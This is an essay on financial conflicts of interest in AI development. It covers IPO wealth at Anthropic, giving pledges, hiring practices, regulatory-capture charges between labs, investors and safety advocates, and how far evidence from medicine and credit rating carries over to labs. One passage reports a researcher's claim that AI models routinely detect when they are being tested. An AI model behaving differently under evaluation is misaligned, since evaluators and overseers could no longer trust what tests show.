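| $1 million | all | $500,000 | 0.69 |
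| $44 million | all | $22 million | 0.69 |
| $44 million | $24 million | $32 million | 0.32 |
| $44 million | $4 million | $42 million | 0.05 |
| $10 million (an employee who sold 10% on the first day) | $9 million | $5.5 million | 0.60 |
| $20 billion (a founder who sold $280 million) | $19.72 billion | $10.14 billion | 0.68 |

Cash matters even more to someone who fears that the shares could become worthless. If they did, she would lose 0.79 with $20 million in the bank and $24 million in shares, but 6.1 with $100,000 in the bank and the rest in shares. Wealth held in company shares makes people independent of their employer once they have converted it into something else, which most Anthropic staff cannot yet do because of the lock-up. The argument that great wealth limits the effect applies much better to the 75 or so people who each sold $30 million of OpenAI stock in 2025.

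These results assume that the value of money follows a logarithm. If the value of each extra dollar falls faster than that as wealth grows, great wealth by itself weakens the incentive. In 2008 Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell used happiness surveys from more than 50 countries to estimate the rate at 1.26, on a scale where the logarithm is 1. At that rate, the loss of well-being from a halved share price would be about 37% as large for the holder of $44 million as for the holder of $1 million, and about 8% as large for a founder with $20 billion. At a rate of 2, the loss for the holder of $44 million would be only 2% as large. Great wealth may well reduce the incentive somewhat, but the surveys cover people on ordinary incomes, and applying their results to a founder is close to guesswork.

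Rich people also care about money for reasons other than spending it. An employee who watched her awards rise from $42 million to $59 million in ten days may feel a return to $42 million as a loss, even if she never planned to spend the difference. Others care how they rank among their friends. Doctors are well paid too, yet their prescribing seems to respond to payments that are trivial compared with their incomes.

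This doesn't show that the incentive is strong. A loss of 0.69 may matter much less to an engineer than her reputation or her children's safety, whether she has $1 million or $44 million.

### How far research on well-being reaches

Researchers have long disagreed about whether money stops making people happier above a certain income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' daily mood stopped improving above a household income of about $75,000, although people with higher incomes still rated their lives more highly. Matthew Killingsworth challenged this in 2021 with data from a phone app that had asked about 33,000 employed adults at random moments how they felt. Their mood rose with the logarithm of income, with no plateau.

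Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers then reanalysed the data in a 2023 paper. They found that mood stopped improving above around $100,000 only among the least happy fifth of people. Among the happiest 30%, mood rose faster above that income. The overall differences were small, with typical happiness about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000.

Very few people in these data earned more than $500,000 a year. In 2018, Grant Donnelly and colleagues published surveys of more than 4,000 millionaires. Those with more than roughly $8 million to $10 million were only modestly happier than those with less. In a 2024 paper, Killingsworth added people worth millions or billions, who rated their life satisfaction between 5.5 and 6 out of 7, compared with about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000. One of his samples was 49 people from a list of the richest Americans,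 surveyed in the 1980s.

This evidence counts against the idea that money stops mattering to people once they are modestly comfortable, but it provides almost no information about the difference between $22 million and $44 million. Being happier may also help people earn more. And an employee's judgment would be influenced by how much she expects to enjoy the money, which may differ from how much she eventually enjoys it.

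### Promises to give the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, together worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Each would keep about $4 billion on average. If that $4 billion stayed in Anthropic shares, a halving of the price would still lower a founder's logarithmic utility by 0.69, because the pledge reduces the fortune without diversifying it.

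The pledged 80% can still matter to a founder, because people who promise money to charity usually care what it achieves. Suppose an employee plans to give $8 million to a cause that already receives $1 billion a year, and that the good the cause does rises with the logarithm of its total funding. A second $8 million would do 99% as much good as the first, since either gift is tiny compared with the whole budget. If she already had $1 million and spent the money on herself instead, the second $8 million would be worth only 29% as much to her as the first, assuming her benefit also rises with the logarithm of her wealth. A generous person may therefore have more reason than a selfish one to want a higher share price.

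This effect would be weaker for the founders because their gifts are so large. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, and $112 billion is more than many smaller fields could use well. The founders' last billion would probably do much less good than their first.

Anthropic's matching scheme magnifies the stake of staff who give. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of them take part. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees, so someone who pledges 100,000 shares on the better terms directs 400,000 to charity. If the price fell from $83 to $41.50, the shares she pledged would lose $4.15 million in value, and the charities would lose $16.6 million in total. The paper cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw $53 billion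 in matching shares at a price of $95. Together these come to about 800 million shares, so each $1 change in the price adds or removes about $800 million of charitable money.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million shares, works in a similar way. The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, which would put the next threshold at about $124.50 a share. On 4 December the shares came within 33 cents of that price.

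A donor who sincerely wants to do as much good as possible has a motive for accuracy that an ordinary shareholder lacks, because the harm a dangerous model could do to strangers could easily outweigh her donations. But that harm is uncertain and in the future, while she can look up the value of her gift every day. A good cause may also make it easier to accept a convenient answer. In four experiments that Scott Wiltermuth published in 2011, people were more likely to cheat when they split the proceeds with someone else, even an anonymous stranger, than when they kept everything. Those were small deceptions in a laboratory, so the finding may not apply to safety assessments.

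The founders' giving pledges are also not binding. Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Their lock-up could last up to a year from 18 November 2026, though they may be able to sell or give away some shares after about six months. After the lock-up, they have little reason to keep their shares for the sake of control. A founder needs to keep only 2% of the shares she held at the listing to retain her say in the special controlling vote, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

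Amodei presented the pledge as a response to the concentration of wealth, which he fears could "break society", so it would be unfair to judge it by whether it removes conflicts of interest. Removing them would require people to give their shares irrevocably to someone who then sold them. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and Cari Tuna took a partial step. AsiaOne reports that they moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. If the non-profit keeps the shares, though, its budget still depends on their value.

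### Brockman's journal and testimony

In 2017, while OpenAI's founders were debating whether to turn it into a business, Greg Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawsuit made the entry public. Fortune (2026) dates it to September 2017 and notes that the judge quoted it when she sent the case to trial. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives the date as August 2018, but the same passage discusses how to "get out from Elon", and Musk had left the board by then.

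Brockman testified in May 2026 that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake*, 2026). He pointed out that when he received his stake in 2018, there was no sign that OpenAI would ever make money. He called the journal entry an "expression of a frustration, not a plan" (*OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*). OpenAI had already complained in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk was cherry-picking snippets that read very differently in context.

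Both the entry and the testimony could be sincere. People don't act on everything they write in a journal, and a person can think about becoming a billionaire while caring more about something else. The entry is still better evidence than the testimony, because Brockman wrote it for himself, long before he had a fortune to defend in court. It shows that money was on his mind as he weighed what kind of company OpenAI should become, but not that money decided the matter. The published passages also contain nothing about whether any model was dangerous.

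Even if the testimony is true, it does not rule out a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense. People who say that pay was secondary to the mission are in the same position as most doctors with consulting contracts, who have a conflict of interest even though the money matters less to them than their patients do.

Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked why Brockman had not given OpenAI's non-profit the other $29 billion if $1 billion was all he had wanted. According to Sherwood News, Brockman hesitated, then said he had asked Altman how to donate his money. Brockman also admitted that he had never made a $100,000 donation to OpenAI that he had mentioned in a 2015 email to a potential donor, but disputed that the email was a lie. His fortune is nearly thirty times the figure in his journal, and he has kept it. That fits logarithmic utility better than the idea that people reach a point where they have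 enough. But he may have other reasons, including tax, the lack of a public market for the shares and a wish to decide carefully where the money goes.

### Asking applicants about a worthless share

Before hiring applicants, Anthropic tries to find out whether they care about its mission. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee, and one applicant told Mills they were asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The wording seems to vary, since other applicants remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue, and a former employee said that interviewers get suggested questions rather than a script. Two former employees said that the question was not always part of the process, though posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest that interviewers were asking it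 in 2025.

Answering honestly may hurt an applicant's chances. One Blind user told an interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and had the impression that the interviewer disliked the answer. Some applicants also prepare by paying more than $4,000 for private coaching, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, and Anthropic advertises base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for some engineers.

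Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants would accept the loss and that 48 of them give a good answer. If 15 of the other 50 also give a good answer, 76% of those who pass are sincere. If coaching raises that 15 to 35, the figure drops to 58%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from picking applicants at random. The second case seems more realistic because journalists have now published the question.

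The interview also takes place before the applicant owns any shares, when it is easy to accept losing them. Four years later, the same person may have $10 million in shares. The question could still help, because new staff learn from it that their employer claims to put safety above the share price, which might make it easier for them to object later.

A source told Mills that Amodei has wondered whether newer employees join for the right reasons. Research on recruitment partly supports his worry. In Uganda, Erika Deserranno advertised the same job as a village health promoter with different expected earnings. When the advertised earnings were higher, people thought the work did less for the community, and those who most wanted to help were less likely to apply. But in Zambia, Nava Ashraf and colleagues found that health workers recruited with advertisements about career prospects did better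 work than those recruited with appeals to serve the community. The sums in both countries were tiny compared with an Anthropic grant.

### Whether believing in a mission protects judgment

A sense of duty can reduce bias, as it did for the advisers in Sah's experiment on disclosure. Anthropic has also made decisions that looked expensive. It refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts as a result, and it limited access to its Mythos model because of safety concerns. Mills notes that it is unclear whether these choices lost money overall, since Anthropic's app rose to the top of the US download charts after the military dispute.

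Other research suggests that people who feel they have sacrificed something become more comfortable with taking money. Sah and Loewenstein asked 301 doctors in training in the United States whether it was acceptable to accept gifts from industry. In the control group, 22% said it was. The share was 48% among those first asked about the hardships of their training, and 60% when the researchers also suggested that such hardships might justify the gifts. Brockman told the court that he and his colleagues had built OpenAI "through blood, sweat and tears". That may well be true, but people who deserve a reward can still have a conflict of interest.

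A related idea in psychology, moral licensing, is that people who do something good then allow themselves to do something worse. By this reasoning, working at a safety-minded lab or pledging a fortune to charity could make someone less careful about her own bias. The evidence is shaky. Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies in 2015 and found a small to medium effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott then corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and their estimates ranged from roughly zero to 0.18. Most of the experiments also measured what people did next, such as whether they gave less to charity, rather than how they judged risks.

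Commitment to an idea seems to be a more serious problem. Researchers who compare two kinds of psychotherapy often believe in one of them, because they developed it or trained in it. Thomas Munder and colleagues reviewed 30 meta-analyses in 2013 and found an average correlation of 0.26 between a researcher's allegiance to a therapy and how well that therapy did. Some researchers surely prefer a therapy because it works, so the correlation overstates the bias. But few of them own shares in a treatment, and most presumably want to help patients, yet their results still tended to favor the therapy they believed in.

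Belief in an AI lab's mission can be a reason to keep building. Anthropic's prospectus defines the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", so anyone who believes in that purpose already thinks the company should build the technology. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful company can succeed commercially. If careful companies have to lead, they need the best models and a lot of revenue, and a long delay then looks like a danger to the mission as well as to the share price. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to build better AI, a step that Coxon and his fellow protesters want to ban.

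This reasoning could be correct, but an engineer who accepts it has no motive left to counter the influence of her shares. In the simple model of comfortable beliefs, her hope of helping humanity adds to what she stands to gain if the AI system is safe. That makes bad news harder to accept, as it apparently was for NASA's shuttle managers.

A mission restrains people more if it specifies in advance when they should stop. OpenAI did this for one situation in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building advanced AI before OpenAI did, and to help it. The charter left OpenAI's own leaders to decide whether a project qualified.

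## Conflict-of-interest charges between AI builders and safety advocates

People who disagree about AI risk often say that money explains the other side's view. Critics say developers who call their models safe are protecting their shares, and those who warn of catastrophe are advertising. Others say safety researchers would have no jobs without the alarm. Each accusation has some evidence, and most of the accusers have financial interests of their own.

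### Builders who play the danger down

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for slower AI development and set out a three-part plan for regulating the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives make the dangers worse. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to list its shares and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter about the article, he added that Amodei had not been concerned enough to delay the listing.

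Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing and another $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR, and can use that money to train larger models sooner. A later listing would not have made any existing model safer, but Karpf's complaint is relevant to the pace of development, even though it is weak evidence of what Amodei believes.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model, employees who own shares could act on their interest as shareholders by joining the founders against the trustees. There is no sign that anyone has tried this.

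Amodei answered such worries on the day of the listing by saying that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Any chief executive would probably have said the same. The six-week training delay he announced later that month is better evidence of that resolve, because it could have cost shareholders money.

A conflict-of-interest charge is simpler when it concerns someone who denies the danger altogether, as the investor Marc Andreessen did in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). The essay called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". TIME noted that he was heavily invested in the future he described. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. He may have invested because he already thought AI was safe and useful, so the investments do not show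 that money shaped his opinion.

### Builders who warn of danger

Andreessen's essay is also the best-known source of the opposite accusation, that builders exaggerate the danger. It draws on the theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the rules meant to restrain it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, traces the theory to the economist George Stigler, who showed how small, organised groups lobby for laws that benefit them. The economist Bruce Yandle added that such groups often find allies with moral reasons for wanting the same law. For example, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because the bans removed their legal competitors.

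In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from startups and open-source models. He argued that bootleggers usually get what they want, and cited the US banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, after which the largest banks grew larger. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), an essay published by Andreessen's firm, adds that more than a thousand small banks have closed since those reforms. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the reforms cannot explain all the closures.

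Andreessen may have been thinking of Sam Altman, who had asked the US Senate three weeks before the essay appeared to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Established companies can afford a licence more easily than new ones can. Yet in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before each release would be disastrous, which is hard to reconcile with a steady plan to use licensing against competitors. But OpenAI's interests may have changed as more companies caught up with it.

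Andreessen also suggested that some builders warn of catastrophe out of vanity, because a dangerous invention makes its inventor seem important. He told readers to watch what these people do instead of what they say. He takes the fact that they keep building as a sign that their fear is not quite real, while Karpf takes it as a sign that commercial interests outweigh the fear even if it is real. Their continued building is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot settle which is right.

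#### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

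The best evidence on Sacks's charge is the content of the laws Anthropic supported. It had endorsed a California law, SB 53, whose main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be half the revenue of a startup with $20 million in sales, but less than 2% of the revenue of a company above the threshold. A law with this exemption is a poor way to shut out startups, though it could still help the richest labs against a competitor that has just passed the threshold.

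Amodei rejected the accusation, and Reid Hoffman, an investor and former OpenAI board member, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hoffman was also a director of Microsoft, a major investor in Anthropic's rival OpenAI. But a month later Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic too, so it is hard to say which company his own interests favored.

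Sacks had a stronger case in July 2026, when he objected to attempts to label Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft. These models, which anyone may download and adapt, compete with Anthropic's. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his argument that American companies, including the coding startup Cursor, had also built on them, and that the label would put a "dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. Anthropic would clearly gain if customers avoided such models, but it would gain whether or not the allegations of theft were true, so its interest is not evidence for or against them.

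After Amodei's essay in September, Sacks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down whenever they liked. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks objected to what they wanted in return, accusing them of seeking an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace liability for faulty products. Sacks also questioned whether METR, which Amodei had proposed as an independent monitor, was independent. The same week, he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

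Some people who don't share Sacks's politics or his opposition to regulation also worry about regulatory capture. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, compared the AI companies to the airlines, which captured a federal board that approved no new major carrier in 40 years. From the left, Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but opposed letting Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules. Karpf doubted that METR's monitoring would work like bank supervision, which is backed by the government's power to punish.

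A company could support a joint slowdown out of fear or greed, because it would reduce the danger if Amodei is right and also let the leading labs keep their lead at lower cost. Sacks's challenge to slow down alone is a reasonable test of sincerity, and Anthropic has since passed a small version of it. But a company that fears its competitors has a good reason to want an agreement first, because a long pause by the most careful lab might only put a less careful one in front. A better test is whether the labs support rules that would burden them more than their rivals, such as outside inspectors with the power to stop a release.

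Sacks has financial interests as well. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, many of which would benefit from lighter regulation. Sacks rejected the story, and government ethics officials had given him waivers to work on AI policy. Under the definition of a conflict of interest used in medicine, the conflict remains even when a waiver permits it.

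### Advocates whose work depends on alarm

Andreessen accused safety advocates of being bootleggers too. He wrote that anyone who takes a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably one, and that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar, objected in notes on Andreessen's essay that one of its supposed examples was a Stanford report by researchers who already worked there and had found many benefits as well as dangers.

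The incentive Andreessen describes is real. A researcher at a safety charity who concluded that the danger was small would find it harder to get her next grant, and she might lose friends and standing in her field. She also probably chose the job because she was already worried, just as a lab attracts people who believe in its products.

Safety advocates do not always have a financial incentive to be alarmed about AI. A safety researcher with the skills to work at Anthropic could probably multiply her income by deciding that building advanced AI is acceptable and taking a job there. Campaigners and policy staff have a stronger financial incentive towards alarm because they have fewer well-paid alternatives.

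McCune charges that advocacy groups use fear as their main tool and take money from "large philanthropic networks" and established companies that gain from less competition. He names no funders and gives no sums, so readers cannot check the claim from his essay. Politico provided better evidence in October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy, which had funded OpenAI, was helping to pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the licensing rules favoured by Open Philanthropy's network would help OpenAI and Anthropic. The host offices chose the fellows, but a congressional office that gets free staff still learns about AI from people supported by one funder.

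Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an unusually important funder of AI safety work. It committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. A broader count gives $63.6 million. Some large gifts come from donors without lab shares. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. But a group that loses one or two donors may be unable to find other funding.

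### Donors who own part of a lab

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who were also among Anthropic's earliest investors. A New York Times story, excerpted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, calls Moskovitz the biggest funder of AI safety non-profits. He also attended Anthropic's board meetings for a time as a non-voting observer.

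The stake that the couple moved into a non-profit in early 2025 was worth $500 million, according to Longterm Wiki, or about ten times what their grantmaker had spent on technical safety research the year before. The Times says only that the stake would now be worth billions. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, and the offer price values it at about $1.5 trillion. The stake would have grown to about $12 billion if the $500 million estimate used the March valuation, or about $4 billion if it used the September one. The actual value would be somewhat lower because Anthropic has issued new shares since.

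The couple's spokesman declined to name the non-profit. If it funds safety research and has kept the shares, some of Anthropic's critics depend on Anthropic's share price without knowing it. Coefficient Giving also has personal ties to the company. Its former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in 2025.

On the day of the listing, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. An investor trying to raise the share price would say the opposite. But the statement put little of his investment at risk, since he asked every frontier lab to slow down, not just Anthropic. He also has a reputation as a safety donor to protect. He has been uneasy before, having supported OpenAI early on and then fallen out with its leaders as it became more commercial.

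Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has both invested in AI developers and funded work on existential risk. He was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. The current value of his Anthropic stake does not seem to be public. He gives tens of millions of dollars a year to existential-risk work, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and in 2023 he signed its open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, which would have delayed the growth of his own investment.

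A safety group that relies on donors like these has an incentive to keep describing AI as dangerous, because that is the problem its donors want to solve, and a conflicting incentive to go easy on Anthropic. So far, the incentive to go easy on Anthropic has not stopped people in the field from criticising the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. It is unclear how many of these critics receive money from Anthropic's shareholders.

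Gifts from Anthropic's staff could make the AI safety field much more dependent on the company. The Associated Press reports that many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and that it is unclear which causes they will support. There is no public total of what they have already given to safety groups. But if 1% of the roughly $23 billion of stock they have reportedly pledged went to AI safety, that would be $230 million, more than four times Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2024. Safety groups that hope for some of this money have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic now. If their criticism of Anthropic became noticeably milder than their criticism of OpenAI once the gifts began, that would suggest the money had an effect.

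Many of these donors are effective altruists, and critics of that movement object to their influence for other reasons. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, dislikes the movement's ideas and regrets that the IPO has made so many of its followers rich.

### Campaign money

Both sides also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation by the states, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its main backers. Meta set aside about another $65 million for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

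These figures date from early in the 2026 campaign, but they cast doubt on the view that the industry is fighting independent advocates. The best-known donor on the safety side was a frontier lab, so observers could see its gift as either proof of sincerity or an investment in favourable rules. Self-interest more easily explains Brockman's support for the other fund, given his stake in OpenAI, though he may also think state regulation would be bad for the country.

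### When the source of a claim matters

Rejecting an argument because the person making it stands to gain is a fallacy called circumstantial ad hominem. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows, the argument is sound no matter who pays the speaker. Andreessen, for example, argues that AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still steers the game towards a win. Andreessen invests in AI, but this objection would be just as strong if he didn't.

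The source of a claim matters when listeners have to take someone's word for it. For example, nobody can retrace how Evan Hubinger of Anthropic arrived at his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, because it rests on his experience, including work that outsiders have not seen. Listeners therefore need to know whether he is competent and honest, and what he would gain or lose if they believed him.

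The same person often makes both claims that outsiders could check and claims that rest on testimony. Jacob Coxon told Mills that AI models detect when someone is testing them, and that this is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. An outside evaluator with access to the models could check that. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is testimony about his colleagues. Because labs control access to their most capable models, many claims that are checkable in principle reach the public as testimony.

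Andreessen writes that it is not enough to "impugn their motives" and that readers should consider both groups' arguments on their merits. He still questions the motives of people who fear extinction, on the ground that their position cannot be tested. Motives do matter more when a claim cannot be tested, but that applies equally to his own confidence that no such danger exists.

#### Comparing the interests

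The labs' side has far more money than the advocates' side. The $50 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety research in 2024 would have covered a year's average stock pay for about 33 OpenAI employees. Anthropic employees' stock awards were worth roughly 4,500 times as much as those grants at the offer price, although the awards are accumulated wealth and the grants are annual spending. If influence depended only on the total amount of money, we should worry much more about developers than about advocates.

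The total amount of money can be misleading, because a charity worker who would lose her whole income may be under more pressure than a developer who has already sold $30 million of stock. It also matters which view a person's financial interests favor. The next table compares what we would expect each person to say, given those interests, with what they have said.

| Person | Financial interest | What it would favour | Public position | Does the interest predict the position? |
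| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marc Andreessen | a firm that backed at least 28 AI startups in 2022 and 2023 | few rules for developers | AI will not destroy the world, and rules protect big companies | yes |
| David Sacks | stakes in many companies with ties to AI | few rules for developers | fear of AI is becoming a panic | yes |
| Dario Amodei | more than $20 billion in Anthropic | rules that slow competitors more than Anthropic | the danger is serious, and all labs should slow down | partly |
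| Salaried safety researcher | grants from worried donors | continued concern about AI | the danger is serious | yes |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Anthropic shares worth billions, held by a non-profit | a higher Anthropic share price | Anthropic and its rivals should slow down | no |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI equity | success for OpenAI | neither OpenAI nor Anthropic acts responsibly | no |

A "yes" in the table makes a person's position weaker evidence about the danger, because they might have taken it whether or not the danger was real. It does not show that they are wrong, since people also choose investments and jobs that fit what they already believe. A "no" is a reason to think someone is sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken about AI, and they may have interests that the table leaves out, such as their reputation.

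Amodei's case is the hardest to judge because he could benefit from either raising alarm or offering reassurance, so the charges against him cannot be settled from his statements alone. His response to a rule that would delay Anthropic's models more than its competitors' would be better evidence.

Coxon knew that people would judge his warning by his finances. When he said that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he accepted that speakers with something to gain deserve suspicion and argued that he was not one of them. He had removed the most obvious motive for hype, but his post attracted more than 115 million views, and recognition is also a secondary interest. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation had been "orchestrated". That is hard to reconcile with the stock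 Coxon gave up, unless someone had promised to compensate him for it.

A strict version of Coxon's rule would disqualify almost everyone who knows the newest models well, because nearly all of them own or expect shares. Comparing people whose interests differ is more useful. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he publicly said Coxon was correct. Coxon had given up his stake in Anthropic and Hubinger presumably had not, so a wish to raise or protect the company's share price is unlikely to explain why they agreed.

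## How far the evidence carries over to AI developers

Money appears to shift the judgments of drug advisers and credit raters somewhat, while the evidence on executives who own shares is mixed. AI lab staff differ from all of these groups, and the last column of the table shows whether each difference is likely to make the effect larger or smaller.

| | Drug advisers | Credit raters | Corporate insiders | AI lab staff | Likely effect at AI labs |
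| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of stake | mostly fees and small holdings | salary, sometimes shares in the agency | often millions for executives, much less for staff | $42.9 million in average awards at Anthropic's offer price | larger, but may level off |
| Exclusive or spread | often spread over several companies | many clients, one employer | one company | one company at Anthropic and OpenAI, more diluted at Google DeepMind and Meta | larger |
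| Room for discretion | moderate | little for ordinary bonds, a lot for CDOs | moderate, within accounting rules | a lot, because labs choose their own tests and pass marks | larger |
| Speed of feedback | years | months to years, over thousands of bonds | months to years | days for everyday performance, none so far for catastrophe | larger |
| Who bears the harm | patients | investors | customers and shareholders | the public, and in a catastrophe the staff too | mixed |
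| Outside checks | FDA staff make the final decision | rival agencies, investors and regulators | auditors, regulators and courts | outside evaluators, who usually cannot block a release | larger |
| Makes or only judges the product | judges | judges | makes and judges | makes and judges | unclear |

These directions are inferences from other fields, because nobody has measured them at a lab. The number of "larger" entries also doesn't mean that the bias is huge. Corporate insiders resemble lab staff most closely, and research on them has produced some of the least consistent results.

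### Stakes, discretion and outside checks

The average Anthropic award is worth more than 400 times the holding at which the FDA once automatically excluded advisers. That should make the effect on judgment larger, though perhaps not by much. Doctors' prescribing seems to respond to meals worth less than $20, so much of the influence may come from the first small sum. Whether someone has ties to one company or several may matter more than how much those ties are worth, since FDA advisers with ties to only one company seemed to favor it more than those with ties to several.

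Credit raters' errors were largest where they had the most discretion, and AI labs have a great deal of it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* shows how much the choice of standard can matter with an example from social media. Meta's researchers used a lenient test of statistical significance when they looked for benefits to users' well-being. A collaboration between Meta and academics used a much stricter one when it looked for effects on the 2020 US election. The collaboration found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, a result that was not significant under the strict test but would have been under the lenient one. Strict tests are good practice when researchers examine many outcomes at once, so the choice may have been innocent. But a lab that decides what counts as a worrying result has similar freedom to choose its standard.

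Outside checks on AI labs are also weaker than in the older fields. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best third-party assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries. Investors may not provide the missing checks. Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that venture capitalists increasingly give start-up founders more equity and control and promise not to replace them, while start-ups take greater risks.

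Outside assessors help less if the lab chooses and pays them. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, applies the lesson of credit ratings to proposals under which AI developers would hire licensed private verifiers. A verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around for the most lenient one. The government could revoke the licences of lax verifiers, but Weil replies that this requires technical expertise, and private verifiers were proposed because the government lacks it.

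A field experiment in Gujarat, India, is stronger evidence for this worry than the analogy with credit ratings. *Who Audits the Auditors?* compares AI auditing with this experiment, in which outside auditors certified that factories obeyed pollution rules. Their reports were less reliable when the factories chose and paid them. The experiment also introduced repeat checks of some auditors' readings, so it does not show how much of the difference came from who paid. Unlike factory auditors, who can measure smoke, auditors of an AI model often have to decide what to measure.

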